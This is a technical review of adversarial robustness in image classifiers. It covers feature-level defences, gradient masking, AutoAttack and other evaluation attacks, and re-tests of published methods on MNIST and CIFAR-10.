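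For each class, they then search for one small perturbation that, when added to images of that class, keeps the prediction correct and makes the loss less sensitive to the fragile channels. On CIFAR-10, adding these perturbations to the test images before the attack raised a PGD-trained network's accuracy under PGD from 46.5% to 69.2%. This isn't a defence in itself, because choosing the right perturbation requires knowing the image's class.

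To make a proxy, Lee and Ro add the class's perturbation to a random training image of that class and record the resulting features. They then fine-tune the network with its usual adversarial loss plus a term that pulls each image's features towards its class's proxy and away from the other proxies. They renew the proxies every five passes through the data and don't use them at test time. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies at 8/255, in percent.

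| Network and training | Clean, without proxies | Clean, with proxies | AutoAttack, without proxies | AutoAttack, with proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD | 83.8 | 84.5 | 47.0 | 48.9 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 83.0 | 84.0 | 47.0 | 49.8 |
| WideResNet-28-10, PGD | 85.5 | 86.8 | 49.9 | 51.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10, TRADES | 85.2 | 86.8 | 49.8 | 52.0 |

The gains are small but appear in every row, over baselines of normal strength and with no loss of clean accuracy. They are also more believable than most of the larger gains from methods that use class geometry, because they were measured with AutoAttack.

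An ablation suggests that the target matters more than the pulling and pushing. When Lee and Ro used the features of ordinary images as targets for the PGD-trained ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at 47.0%. Averaging the robust features of a class into one target gave 47.1%. The second result is puzzling because an average should represent the class at least as well as one random example. Lee and Ro suggest only that averaging could change what the features represent.

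They also designed an attack that makes the loss as sensitive as possible to the fragile channels. Accuracy under this attack was still about three points higher with proxies (23.2%) than without them (20.1%). Both figures are far below those for AutoAttack at nearly the same radius, so this attack probably allowed larger changes to the image.

### The information bottleneck

All these methods try to keep what identifies the class and discard other details that an attack could use. Information theory has a name for this aim, the information bottleneck: features should depend as much as possible on the label and as little as possible on the rest of the input. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, turn it into a training loss:

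$$L + \lambda_x\sum_j \mathrm{HSIC}(X, Z_j) - \lambda_y\sum_j \mathrm{HSIC}(Y, Z_j)$$

X stands for the images, Y for the labels and Z_j for the features at layer j. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other. It is much easier to compute than mutual information, the usual measure. For a batch of n images, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}(X,Z) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\operatorname{tr}(K_X H K_Z H)$$

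where K_X lists how similar each pair of images is, K_Z does the same for their features, and H subtracts the averages.

For two images, the formula reduces to (1 − a)(1 − b), where a is the similarity of the images and b is the similarity of their features. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the value is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. It falls to zero when both images have the same features. The label term has the opposite effect. If label similarity is 1 for matching labels and 0 for different ones, this term is zero for two cats and 1 − b for a cat and a truck. The complete penalty pulls the features of the two cats together, and pushes those of the cat and the truck apart if λ_y is greater than λ_x(1 − a). A triplet loss has a similar effect, but this penalty uses every pair in the batch and needs no attacked images.

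Wang, Jian and colleagues report that the penalty improves robustness when added to PGD training, TRADES or normal training. They compute the penalty only on clean images, even in adversarial training.

They also prove two theorems for a network with a single output. One shows that a small HSIC(X, Z) at any layer limits how much the output can vary between images. A network that gives every image the same answer meets this condition perfectly, so the label term has to keep the network from doing so.

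Under the other theorem, a small HSIC(X, Z) limits how much a perturbation changes the output on average. The theorem assumes that pixel values follow a normal distribution, which is far from true of MNIST, and it applies only as the perturbation radius approaches zero. The limit also loosens in proportion to the number of pixel values. Most importantly, the theorem as stated covers a single perturbation applied to every image, whereas a real attacker chooses a new one for each image.

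## How should robustness be tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10?

Accuracy under any attack is an upper limit on a network's true robustness, so two papers can report very different figures for equally robust networks if one used a weaker attack. A good test searches thoroughly for adversarial examples within a stated radius. If the defence acts on the network's features, some of the attacks should use those features too.

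### What the attack settings change

Mądry and colleagues varied two settings of PGD against one MNIST network at radius 0.3 and got these accuracies, in percent.

| PGD steps | One start | 20 random starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2 | 90.4 |
| 100 | 91.8 | 89.3 |

With 20 starts, the attack succeeds on an image if any of its runs fools the network. The four figures differ by up to 3.9 points, more than many of the gains reported for feature-level methods.

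The number of steps is of little use without their size, because a pixel that starts at one edge of its allowed range has to move 2ε to reach the other edge, and ten steps of ε/10 cover only half that distance. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses k steps of size 2.5ε/k, for a total of 2.5ε. With ε = 8/255 and 20 steps, each step is 1/255.

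Adding steps also stops helping at some point. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven fixed step sizes, and the loss levelled off below the level their own attack reached, so an attack with 1,000 steps is not necessarily strong.

The attacker's knowledge of the network can matter even more. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 50.0% accuracy under a seven-step attack that used its own gradients. Accuracy was 64.2% when they made the adversarial examples on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they used a normally trained network, almost the same as on clean images.

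Different attacks fool different images, so a test should count an image as fooled if any attack succeeds on it. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested a classifier that has a generative model for each digit and picks the digit whose model best fits the image. At radius 0.3, its accuracy was 13% under the strongest single attack and 8% under all the attacks combined.

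### Why results at different radii are not comparable

Some MNIST papers use a radius of 0.2 and others 0.3, while CIFAR-10 papers often use either 4/255 or 8/255. The larger CIFAR-10 radius lets an attack move a linear feature twice as far. But no fixed rule converts accuracy at one radius into accuracy at another, because the difference depends on how many images have a decision boundary between the two radii.

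JEM-0, a CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested, had 42.55% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 6.36% at 8/255. Someone who compared the first figure with a PGD-trained network's accuracy at 8/255 might conclude that the two networks were about equally robust.

The choice of radius can reverse a ranking. Schott and colleagues compared the PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues with a version of their own classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. At radius 0.3, the PGD-trained network was more accurate, at 88% to 77%. But its accuracy fell to 50% at radius 0.34, while the rounding classifier's did not fall that far until 0.44, so a test at 0.35 would have strongly favoured the rounding classifier.

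The PGD-trained network's accuracy drops so sharply because the network was trained at exactly 0.3. A fair comparison therefore also requires training both networks at the test radius. Training one at 0.2 and the other at 0.3, then testing both at 0.3, would be misleading.

Two methods tested at different radii can still be ranked if the one tested at the larger radius has the higher robust accuracy. A larger radius allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a network's true robust accuracy can't rise with the radius. If method A has 90% robust accuracy at 0.3 and method B has 85% at 0.2, then B has at most 85% at 0.3, and A is more robust at both radii, provided that A's figure comes from a strong attack. If B has 92% at 0.2, these results don't show which method is more robust.

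### How a vanishing gradient hides adversarial examples

PGD usually tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The gradient of this loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

where z_i is the logit of class i, its score before the softmax, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. When p_y is close to 1, every other probability is close to 0, and so is the whole gradient.

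Suppose a network has two classes and gives a cat image a logit of 5 for cat and 3 for truck. The probability of truck is then 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. Suppose also that brightening one pixel raises the truck logit at a rate of 3 and lowers the cat logit at a rate of 1. The gradient of the loss at that pixel is 0.12 × (3 + 1), or about 0.48. It is positive, so PGD brightens the pixel.

Multiplying all the network's logits by 100 doesn't change which class it picks for any image, so it has exactly the same adversarial examples. But the logits for the cat image are now 500 and 300, the probability of truck is about 10⁻⁸⁷, and the gradient is about 5 × 10⁻⁸⁵. The usual 32-bit number format can't hold a positive number that small, so the computer stores it as zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD doesn't change the pixel. If the same happens at every pixel, PGD never leaves its starting point,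 and the network looks robust. Dividing the logits by 100 before computing the loss restores the gradient of 0.48, and the attack works again.

A small but nonzero gradient doesn't cause this problem. If the logits were only ten times larger, the gradient would be about 8 × 10⁻⁸, but its sign would still be positive and PGD would take a full step.

Croce and Hein showed the effect on a real CIFAR-10 network. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD hardly lowered its accuracy. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack far more effective.

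This kind of gradient masking can arise unintentionally during training. Once a network classifies an image correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by making the logits larger. A penalty on hidden features doesn't prevent this, because the final layer's weights can still grow. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary networks that read marks on ballots, after training had made them completely confident.

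### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack deals with badly chosen step sizes and vanishing gradients without tuning by the user. It runs four attacks, two of which are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds.

Auto-PGD searches widely at first and more carefully later by reducing its step size. It begins with steps of 2ε, which are large enough to cross the whole allowed range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it continues from the best image found so far. At radius 8/255, for example, the first steps are 16/255. If only 15 of the first 22 raise the loss, the attack switches to steps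 of 8/255.

One version of Auto-PGD uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{wrong} - z_{correct}}{z_{first} - z_{third}}$$

Here z_wrong is the highest logit of any wrong class, and z_first and z_third are the highest and third-highest logits overall. If the logits are 5 for the correct class and 3 and 1 for the next two, the DLR is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so enlarging the logits can't mask this gradient. The value approaches 0 as the attack narrows the gap between the top two classes, and it becomes positive once a wrong class has the highest logit. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant, which aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

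Changing the attack's loss lowered accuracy more than adapting its step size did. Croce and Hein averaged accuracy under attack over 43 networks. Under the best version of PGD with a fixed step size, the average was 54.84% with cross-entropy loss and 50.47% with DLR loss. Under Auto-PGD, which adapts the step size, it was 54.00% and 48.53%.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. It treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current image and moves towards it. Suppose the correct class's logit is 2 higher than the other class's, and the absolute values of the entries in the gradient of that difference add up to 10. If the boundary were flat, changing each pixel by 2/10 = 0.2 in the right direction would reach it. The attack succeeds if the smallest perturbation it finds is within the radius. FAB uses the gradients of the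 logits, so a softmax that gives a probability of almost 1 doesn't stop it.

Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes the pixels in randomly placed squares, runs the network, and keeps the change if the scores move in the attacker's favour. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 tries per image. On CIFAR-10 it is usually weaker than the gradient attacks. For example, it left a PGD-trained network with 53.10% accuracy, compared with 44.28% for Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss. But on MNIST it was the strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks, or tied for strongest, on all nine networks that Croce and Hein tested.

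Each of the four attacks fails badly on some networks. In its worst case, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best of the four did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB, and less than 12 for Auto-PGD with the DLR loss.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, and their results show why it should not be the only one. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of a network with k-Winners-Take-All layers to 18.50%. When they gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten starts, that attack alone reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

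### Signs that an attack has failed

Some results are impossible if the attack works properly. For example, FGAA's accuracy was higher under attack than on clean images, and DeepDefense's was higher under AutoAttack than under one of AutoAttack's components. Accuracy also shouldn't rise with the radius, but *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports that it did for one of its networks under Auto-PGD. Every network should fail at a very large radius, so it is worth increasing the radius until accuracy reaches zero.

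Another useful check is to compare attacks that have different information. An attacker with the true gradients should normally do at least as well as one without them. *Keep It Real* (2025) applies this check to defences that compress an image before classifying it. One defence did well against attacks that used gradients computed through the compression step. But it was clearly masking its gradients, because it failed against attacks without gradients and against attacks that replaced the compression step with a smoother network when computing gradients. Against another defence, the true gradients gave the strongest attack or came close, which suggests real robustness. At 16/255, however, the substitute gradients sometimes worked better, so even that defence had to be tested with both.

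*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) gives a good reason not to accept a smooth loss curve in place of a strong attack, though researchers sometimes offer a smooth loss as evidence that a network is not masking its gradients. The study recorded every step of PGD on 3,000 images per network from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST. Networks trained at radius 0.1 and at radius 0.2 had quite different robust accuracies, but their losses rose in much the same way, and so did the agreement between each network's gradients from one step to the next. The number of steps before a network failed distinguished them better. The study used only one small architecture.

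Even standard baselines need these checks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, describes evidence that some hyperparameter settings cause gradient masking in TRADES, which makes it look more robust than it is. A new method could then seem worse than TRADES when it isn't. The review also finds that no single procedure yet handles masking in every kind of system.

### Attacks designed for feature-level defences

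AutoAttack looks only at the input and the final scores. A feature penalty trains the hidden layers on the perturbations that one training attack finds, and other perturbations may still move the features a long way. An adaptive attack can look for these by including feature distortion in its own objective:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big) + \lambda\sum_l \frac{\|h_l(x+\delta)-h_l(x)\|^2}{\|h_l(x)\|^2}$$

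Here h_l(x) denotes the features at layer l. The attack still changes only pixels and stays within the usual radius. A positive λ favors large changes in the features, which can provide a usable gradient when the gradient of the final loss has vanished. The attack has to start from a random point because the distortion and its gradient are both zero at the clean image.

A negative λ has the opposite effect, as in Jin and colleagues' training attack, and is the better choice against a defence that suppresses unusual features. An evaluator doesn't know in advance which sign will work, so it makes sense to try several positive and several negative values.

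An attack succeeds only if the network mislabels the image, however much it distorts the internal features. With a large λ, an attack may use its whole perturbation to change features that hardly affect the answer. The final result should combine these runs with ordinary PGD and AutoAttack, so that adding the distortion runs can only lower the reported accuracy.

LAFEAT uses hidden layers differently. Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, leave the defended network unchanged and train a small classifier on the features of each block of layers. The classifier averages each channel over the image and predicts the class from those averages. The attack then perturbs the image to fool a mixture of the final output and one of these hidden classifiers:

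$$z = (1-w)\,\frac{z_{out}}{m_{out}} + w\,\frac{z_{hid}}{m_{hid}}$$

Here z_out and z_hid are the two sets of class scores, and m is the margin by which the correct class leads in each set. Dividing by the margin keeps the gradient from vanishing. In the example with logits of 500 and 300, the scaled lead is 1 instead of 200, and the probability of truck is 27% instead of almost zero. The attack tries several values of w. If it fools the hidden classifier before the network, it switches entirely to the final output.

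LAFEAT lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack on all 20 CIFAR-10 defences that Yu and colleagues tested, with fewer passes through the network. The second-to-last block was usually the most useful one to attack. The difference between the two attacks was at most 0.16 percentage points on the twelve networks that kept more than 43% accuracy under AutoAttack, and between 0.22 and 2.26 points on the other eight. So attacking hidden layers helped most against defences that were already weak, and LAFEAT would rarely change the ranking of the better ones. The latent attack of Kumari and colleagues, which also uses a hidden layer to guide changes to the image, is about as strong as PGD.

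LAFEAT is a general attack, so a defence with an unusual component still needs to be tested with an attack aimed at that component. For example, channel-wise activation suppressing adds extra classifiers to the network, and it looked almost invulnerable when attacks targeted only the final output.

Researchers often do adaptive attacks badly, even when they try. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose creators had already attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, so they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

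*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published defences when given their code. The best agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of the real ones, and a stronger language model broke 21% of the real ones. Language models have become much better at programming since those results were published in March 2025, so they should now be able to break more defences. However, a language model's failure to break a defence would be no better proof of robustness than a person's.

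Recent advice on evaluation has changed little. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) warns against gradient masking, badly configured attacks and tests that leave out adaptive attacks. Most misleading results in this field involve at least one of these problems.

### What MNIST can show

One weakness of MNIST as a test is that a network can become fairly robust on it just by rounding pixels to black or white. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports that about 82% of MNIST pixels are close to 0 and 8% are close to 1, with the rest spread fairly evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. If a network rounds each pixel at 0.5, an attack of radius 0.3 can't flip a background pixel, because raising it from 0 to 0.3 still leaves it below the threshold. The attack can flip only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8, which by these figures is about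 59 of the 784 pixels in an average image. At radius 0.2, it can flip about 39.

Schott and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network on rounded images, without adversarial training. At radius 0.3, it kept 64% accuracy under all their attacks combined, while the same kind of network without rounding kept 0%. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues did better at that radius, keeping 88%. But for both the PGD-trained network and the one with rounding, half of the images had adversarial examples within radius 0.34.

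Schmidt and colleagues tried a softer version of the same idea, replacing the first layer of a network with two fixed filters that ignore small pixel values. Without adversarial training, this network came close to the best robustness of the time at radius 0.1. They explain this with two theoretical models. In their model of nearly binary data, a classifier with thresholds needs no more training images to be robust than to be accurate. In their model where pixel values vary continuously, every learning method needs many more images to be robust, and the extra number grows with the number of pixels.

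Networks seem to learn the same trick through adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues found that their robust MNIST network used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single nonzero weight. These filters scale the image and set everything below a threshold to zero. This may explain why Square Attack does so well on MNIST. Below the threshold the gradient is zero, so it gives PGD no sign that a larger change to a dark pixel would have an effect, while a random search can try that change directly.

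Some evidence counts against such a simple explanation. Mądry and colleagues built thresholds and the other features they had noticed into a network by hand, and PGD fooled it on every test image. Thresholds alone are therefore not always enough for robustness, which probably depends on how the rest of the network adapts to them during training.

A robust MNIST network may also resist only the kind of attack it trained on. When Schott and colleagues let an attacker change just 12 pixels by any amount, the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell to 0%, while a normally trained one kept 19%. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes the opposite failure in a network that rounds its input. People see a different digit after the attack, but rounding makes the old and new images identical, so the network's features don't change and it confidently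 keeps the old label.

*Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) raises the same concern about classifiers that look up bit patterns in memory instead of multiplying by weights. It tests them separately on random pixel changes and on attacks that search for pixels to push across a threshold, since a classifier that withstands random changes may still fail against the attacks.

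MNIST is still useful for finding failures with little compute, because a method that has no robustness there is unlikely to do better on photographs. But high accuracy under perturbations of size 0.3 doesn't show that a feature penalty has produced better features, because the network may only have learned to ignore small pixel values. A fair test would include a baseline network with rounded inputs and check whether the penalty adds robustness beyond what rounding provides.

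### What CIFAR-10 can show

CIFAR-10 is a better test of features than MNIST because its pixel values are not close to black or white. Schmidt and colleagues also tried their threshold filters on CIFAR-10 and found no significant difference from the standard network. A method that improves robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 must therefore do something other than thresholding.

MNIST and CIFAR-10 also differ in how well robustness carries over to new images. On MNIST, a PGD-trained network is nearly as robust on test images as on training images. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues' network resisted attacks on almost all of its training images but only 47% of the test images. A feature penalty might help by reducing this gap, or it might only seem to help because the baseline trained for too long. To distinguish these explanations, the comparison should include each network's best checkpoint, chosen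 on images outside the final test set.

Even with all 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, so small differences between networks may be due to chance. Testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise but doesn't remove the variation between training runs. Confirming a gain of half a point therefore requires training each network with several random seeds.

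A good result at 8/255 shows robustness only to small changes to each pixel. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tests 16 networks against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. When they counted only the worst result for each network, every network did worse than random guessing.

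## How much of the reported gain remains under stronger attacks?

Latent adversarial training and the triplet loss kept most of their reported gains when Croce and Hein re-tested them with AutoAttack in 2020. Feature scattering and class prototypes lost all of theirs and were less robust than ordinary PGD training. The remaining gains were over a weak baseline, though, and other researchers have matched or beaten them just by running adversarial training better. The highest CIFAR-10 scores since 2020 come mostly from large networks and millions of generated images.

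### The 2020 re-test

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks that contain no random components. They used the original networks where they could get them and retrained the others with the published code. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one network, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks.

These are their results, in percent, for four feature-level methods and three versions of ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The numbers after "WideResNet" give the network's depth and how many times wider it is than a standard network.

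| Training | Network | Clean | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.80 | 53.04 | 49.12 |
| Triplet loss | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.21 | 50.03 | 47.41 |
| Feature scattering | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.98 | 60.60 | 36.64 |
| Prototypes | ResNet-110 | 89.16 | 32.32 | 0.28 |
| PGD training (Mądry) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 |
| PGD training (Engstrom) | ResNet-50 | 87.03 | 53.29 | 49.25 |
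| PGD training, stopped early (Rice) | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.34 | 58.00 | 53.42 |

The ordinary networks also lost 3.0 to 4.6 points, so a drop of that size mostly reflects the stronger attack. The drops of 3.9 points for latent adversarial training and 2.6 points for the triplet loss are therefore not unusual.

Kumari and colleagues reported a gain of 6.9 points over PGD fine-tuning. Under AutoAttack, their network was 5.1 points ahead of the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The triplet loss had a reported gain of 4.8 points and a lead of 3.4 points under AutoAttack. All three networks have the same architecture, so size doesn't explain the differences in accuracy between them.

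The re-test of the prototype defence may cover a different version from the one Mustafa and colleagues reported, because neither of the accuracies they gave for their network trained with PGD examples matches the table.

### Why two of the defences failed

Croce and Hein also attacked each network with several versions of PGD, which helps to show what went wrong. Each version used 100 steps and five restarts. In the table below, small steps are a tenth of the radius and large steps are twice the radius. DLR (difference of logits ratio) is AutoAttack's scale-invariant loss. Accuracies are in percent.

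| Attack | PGD training (Mądry) | Latent | Triplet | Scattering | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, small steps | 44.93 | 51.85 | 49.71 | 67.38 | 17.04 |
| Cross-entropy, large steps | 46.46 | 52.95 | 50.69 | 57.31 | 4.39 |
| DLR, small steps | 46.49 | 51.97 | 50.79 | 55.69 | 22.16 |
| DLR, large steps | 48.13 | 53.58 | 52.03 | 46.57 | 4.90 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 44.28 | 49.15 | 47.44 | 37.29 | 1.13 |
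| Square Attack, no gradients | 53.10 | 58.20 | 56.98 | 59.12 | 33.91 |

On the first three networks, large steps make the attack slightly weaker, changing the loss makes little difference, and the attack without gradients is clearly the weakest. One would expect this if the gradients give the attacker useful information.

The network trained with feature scattering kept 64.42% accuracy under AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack but only 37.29% under the targeted DLR attack, a strong sign of gradient masking. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, also lowered accuracy more than the cross-entropy attack did.

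Very large scores, which make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, probably don't explain this result. Carlini and Wagner's loss is the difference between the highest wrong score and the right one, so unlike DLR it changes when the scores are rescaled. Yet with small steps it left 55.98% accuracy, almost the same as the 55.69% for DLR. Both losses focus on the gap between the right class and the highest-scoring wrong class.

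Label smoothing may be part of the explanation. Zhang and Wang trained their network to give the wrong classes about half of the probability. If nine wrong classes share 50% equally, each gets about 5.6%, and the cross-entropy gradient gives all nine the same weight. An attack that follows this gradient pushes up nine scores at once, when raising one would be enough. A targeted attack avoids this by aiming at one class at a time. Switching Auto-PGD from the untargeted to the targeted DLR loss lowered the accuracy of the feature scattering network from 48.96% to 37.29%. The same switch lowered the accuracy of the network of Mądry and colleagues only from 46.03% to 44.28%.

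Step size also mattered. Croce and Hein describe PGD with very large steps as an "informed random search", which can succeed when following the gradient closely fails. Four other networks in their re-test were easier to fool with large steps under the cross-entropy loss, and their accuracies under AutoAttack were 23 to 40 points lower than reported.

For the prototype defence, the attack's step size mattered much more than its loss. With either of the two losses, small steps left about 17% to 22% accuracy and large steps left less than 5%. Mustafa and colleagues had tested with ten small steps, which was about the most favourable choice for their defence. Square Attack left 33.91%, close to the reported figure, so it would have been little help in finding the problem.

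The failure is even clearer on MNIST. Taghanaki and colleagues' defence, which passes features through a kernel mapping meant to reduce the effect of perturbations, had a reported accuracy of 64.25% at radius 0.3. Croce and Hein retrained it and measured 0.00%. PGD with the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at about 20% at every step size they tried, but switching to either of the other two losses reduced it to zero.

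The accuracy of the PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 89.62% to 88.50% in the same re-test. The best MNIST network reached 93.96%, and its training method allows a proof that no attack within the radius can push its accuracy below 93.32%. Together, the attack result and the proof place its true robust accuracy within a 0.64-point range, which attacks alone could not do.

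### How strong was the baseline?

Latent adversarial training scores five points higher than the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' network. But Engstrom and colleagues reached 49.25% with ordinary adversarial training and a smaller network, so latent adversarial training shows no gain over their network.

Rice and colleagues stopped training before robustness on new images began to fall, and reached 53.42%, but their network is twice as wide as the one Kumari and colleagues used. TRADES is a fairer comparison because it used the same architecture as Kumari and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10. It reached 53.08%, though at the slightly smaller radius of 0.031 (7.9/255).

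RobustBench also lists 56.17% on that architecture for adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. Methods that don't specifically target hidden features therefore range from 44.04% to 56.17% on the same architecture without extra training images, which makes a gain of three to five points over the lowest result hard to interpret.

Huang (2023) reviews the best CIFAR-10 accuracies under AutoAttack in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. After TRADES and early stopping, Gowal and colleagues reached 57.20%, and Rebuffi and colleagues reached 60.07% with better data augmentation. Huang's network reached 61.10% through changes to its architecture, with 147 million weights instead of the 267 million in WideResNet-70-16. Several of these steps changed both the network's size and the training method, so the differences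 in accuracy can't be attributed to single causes. None of the changes Huang names is a feature penalty.

Attacking hidden layers might still improve a well-tuned recipe, which could be tested by running the recipe with and without the attack. In later comparisons of this kind, CIFS and the triplet loss added little or nothing, but robust proxies added two to three points.

### Feature modules since 2021

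*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* compares several of the newer modules on one ResNet-18 under AutoAttack. The paper proposes a rival module, A3, so it isn't a neutral test, but it includes methods that RobustBench doesn't list. These are its CIFAR-10 results for modules added to PGD training, in percent.

| Module | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
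|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04 | 49.12 | 44.28 |
| CAS | 82.45 | 50.02 | 43.40 |
| CIFS | 80.62 | 51.30 | 43.65 |
| Feature separation and recalibration | 82.78 | 51.45 | 45.92 |
| FTA2C | 82.35 | 52.03 | 45.42 |
| FPCM | 85.51 | 49.92 | 46.14 |
| A3 | 84.37 | 58.66 | 47.28 |

CAS and CIFS, the two modules that suppress channels for each image, improved accuracy under PGD but slightly reduced it under AutoAttack. They also lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 and 4.4 points, respectively. Feature separation and recalibration, which is designed to repair fragile features, kept a gain of 1.6 points under AutoAttack. FTA2C builds on this method by aligning clean and attacked features more closely, which raised accuracy under PGD but lowered it under AutoAttack.

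Unlike the other modules, FPCM, which adjusts the low- and high-frequency parts of the features, gained more under AutoAttack (almost two points) than under PGD (less than one). Anyone choosing a module by its PGD result would therefore have rejected one of the better ones.

A3 itself gained 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. It sits after the last block of the network and multiplies each channel by a factor between 0 and 1. A learned mask m, nearly 0 or 1 for each channel, sorts the channels into two groups, and the factors depend on how much of the total activation is in the masked group:

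$$f = \frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}$$

Here s₁ is the sum of the absolute values in all channels, and s₂ is the same sum over only the masked channels. The module multiplies the masked channels by 1 − f and the others by f. If s₁ is 999 and s₂ is 99, then f is 2/3, so the masked channels shrink to a third of their values and the others to two thirds.

During training, A3 also makes a second copy of the features with the channels enlarged instead of reduced, and trains the network to do worse on that copy than on the reduced one. At test time, the network uses only the reduced features. The mask may explain some of the gap between PGD and AutoAttack, because a mask that is nearly on or off gives a gradient attack little information about how to flip it. The module uses smooth functions to avoid gradient masking, but its gap is 11.4 points, more than twice the baseline's 4.8.

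The baseline is again a problem, because PGD training with averaged weights may be about three points more robust than PGD training with A3. In the benchmark that Pan uses, PGD training with averaged weights kept 50.51% accuracy on ResNet-18 under a constraint-relaxation attack, a second strong test besides AutoAttack. The comparison assumes that the two tests agree as closely on this network as on Pan's own networks, where they agree to within 0.01 points.

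### HICAT and the use of better targets

*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) introduces HICAT and makes a more ambitious comparison, with networks trained on up to 100 million generated images. HICAT starts from inverse adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to make the network more confident in the right answer. An earlier method, UIAT, trains the network to give attacked images the same predictions as these inverse examples.

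Luo and colleagues found that the added confidence often came from the background. A network might become surer of a ship by responding more strongly to the water around it. HICAT therefore reduces the background's contribution to the target, but only for images where it seems to mislead. To judge this, it covers the object with noise and compares a classifier's probability for the right class before (p) and after (p'):

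$$b = \frac{s^+ - s^-}{s^+ + s^- + \xi}, \qquad s^+ = \max(0,\,p-p'), \quad s^- = \max(0,\,p'-p)$$

The constant ξ only prevents division by zero. A score near 1 is supposed to mean that the background helps or is harmless, and a score near −1 is supposed to mean that it misleads.

This score has two problems. First, one of s⁺ and s⁻ is always zero, so b is close to 1 or −1 whatever the size of the change. For example, a fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.20 and a fall from 0.51 to 0.50 both give about 1. Second, a large fall when the object disappears shows that the object matters, but doesn't show that its background helps.

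In practice, a small network learns to predict b from the image, and its prediction g can take values between the extremes. HICAT then corrects the target scores:

$$\check z^* = \check z - \frac{1-g}{2}\,\check z_B$$

where ž holds the class scores for the inverse example and ž_B the scores for its background alone. If the right class scores 8 on the whole image and 3 on the background, and g is −0.6, the target becomes 8 − 0.8 × 3 = 5.6. With g = 1 it stays at 8. The network learns to match its predictions on attacked images to these corrected targets. Another term in the loss rewards scores that point in a different direction from the background scores, though a network can also earn this reward by making all its scores larger.

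HICAT acts on the outputs, so it is a feature-level method only in a loose sense, but its comparison on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10 includes feature separation and recalibration. Under AutoAttack, feature separation and recalibration reached 51.74% accuracy, about the same as adversarial weight perturbation at 51.90%. UIAT reached 52.17%, and HICAT reached 54.56%, with a clean accuracy of 85.92%. Adjusting the correction for each image seems to help, despite the problems with the score. HICAT reached only 52.99% with the same weights for every image and 53.73% with one setting per class.

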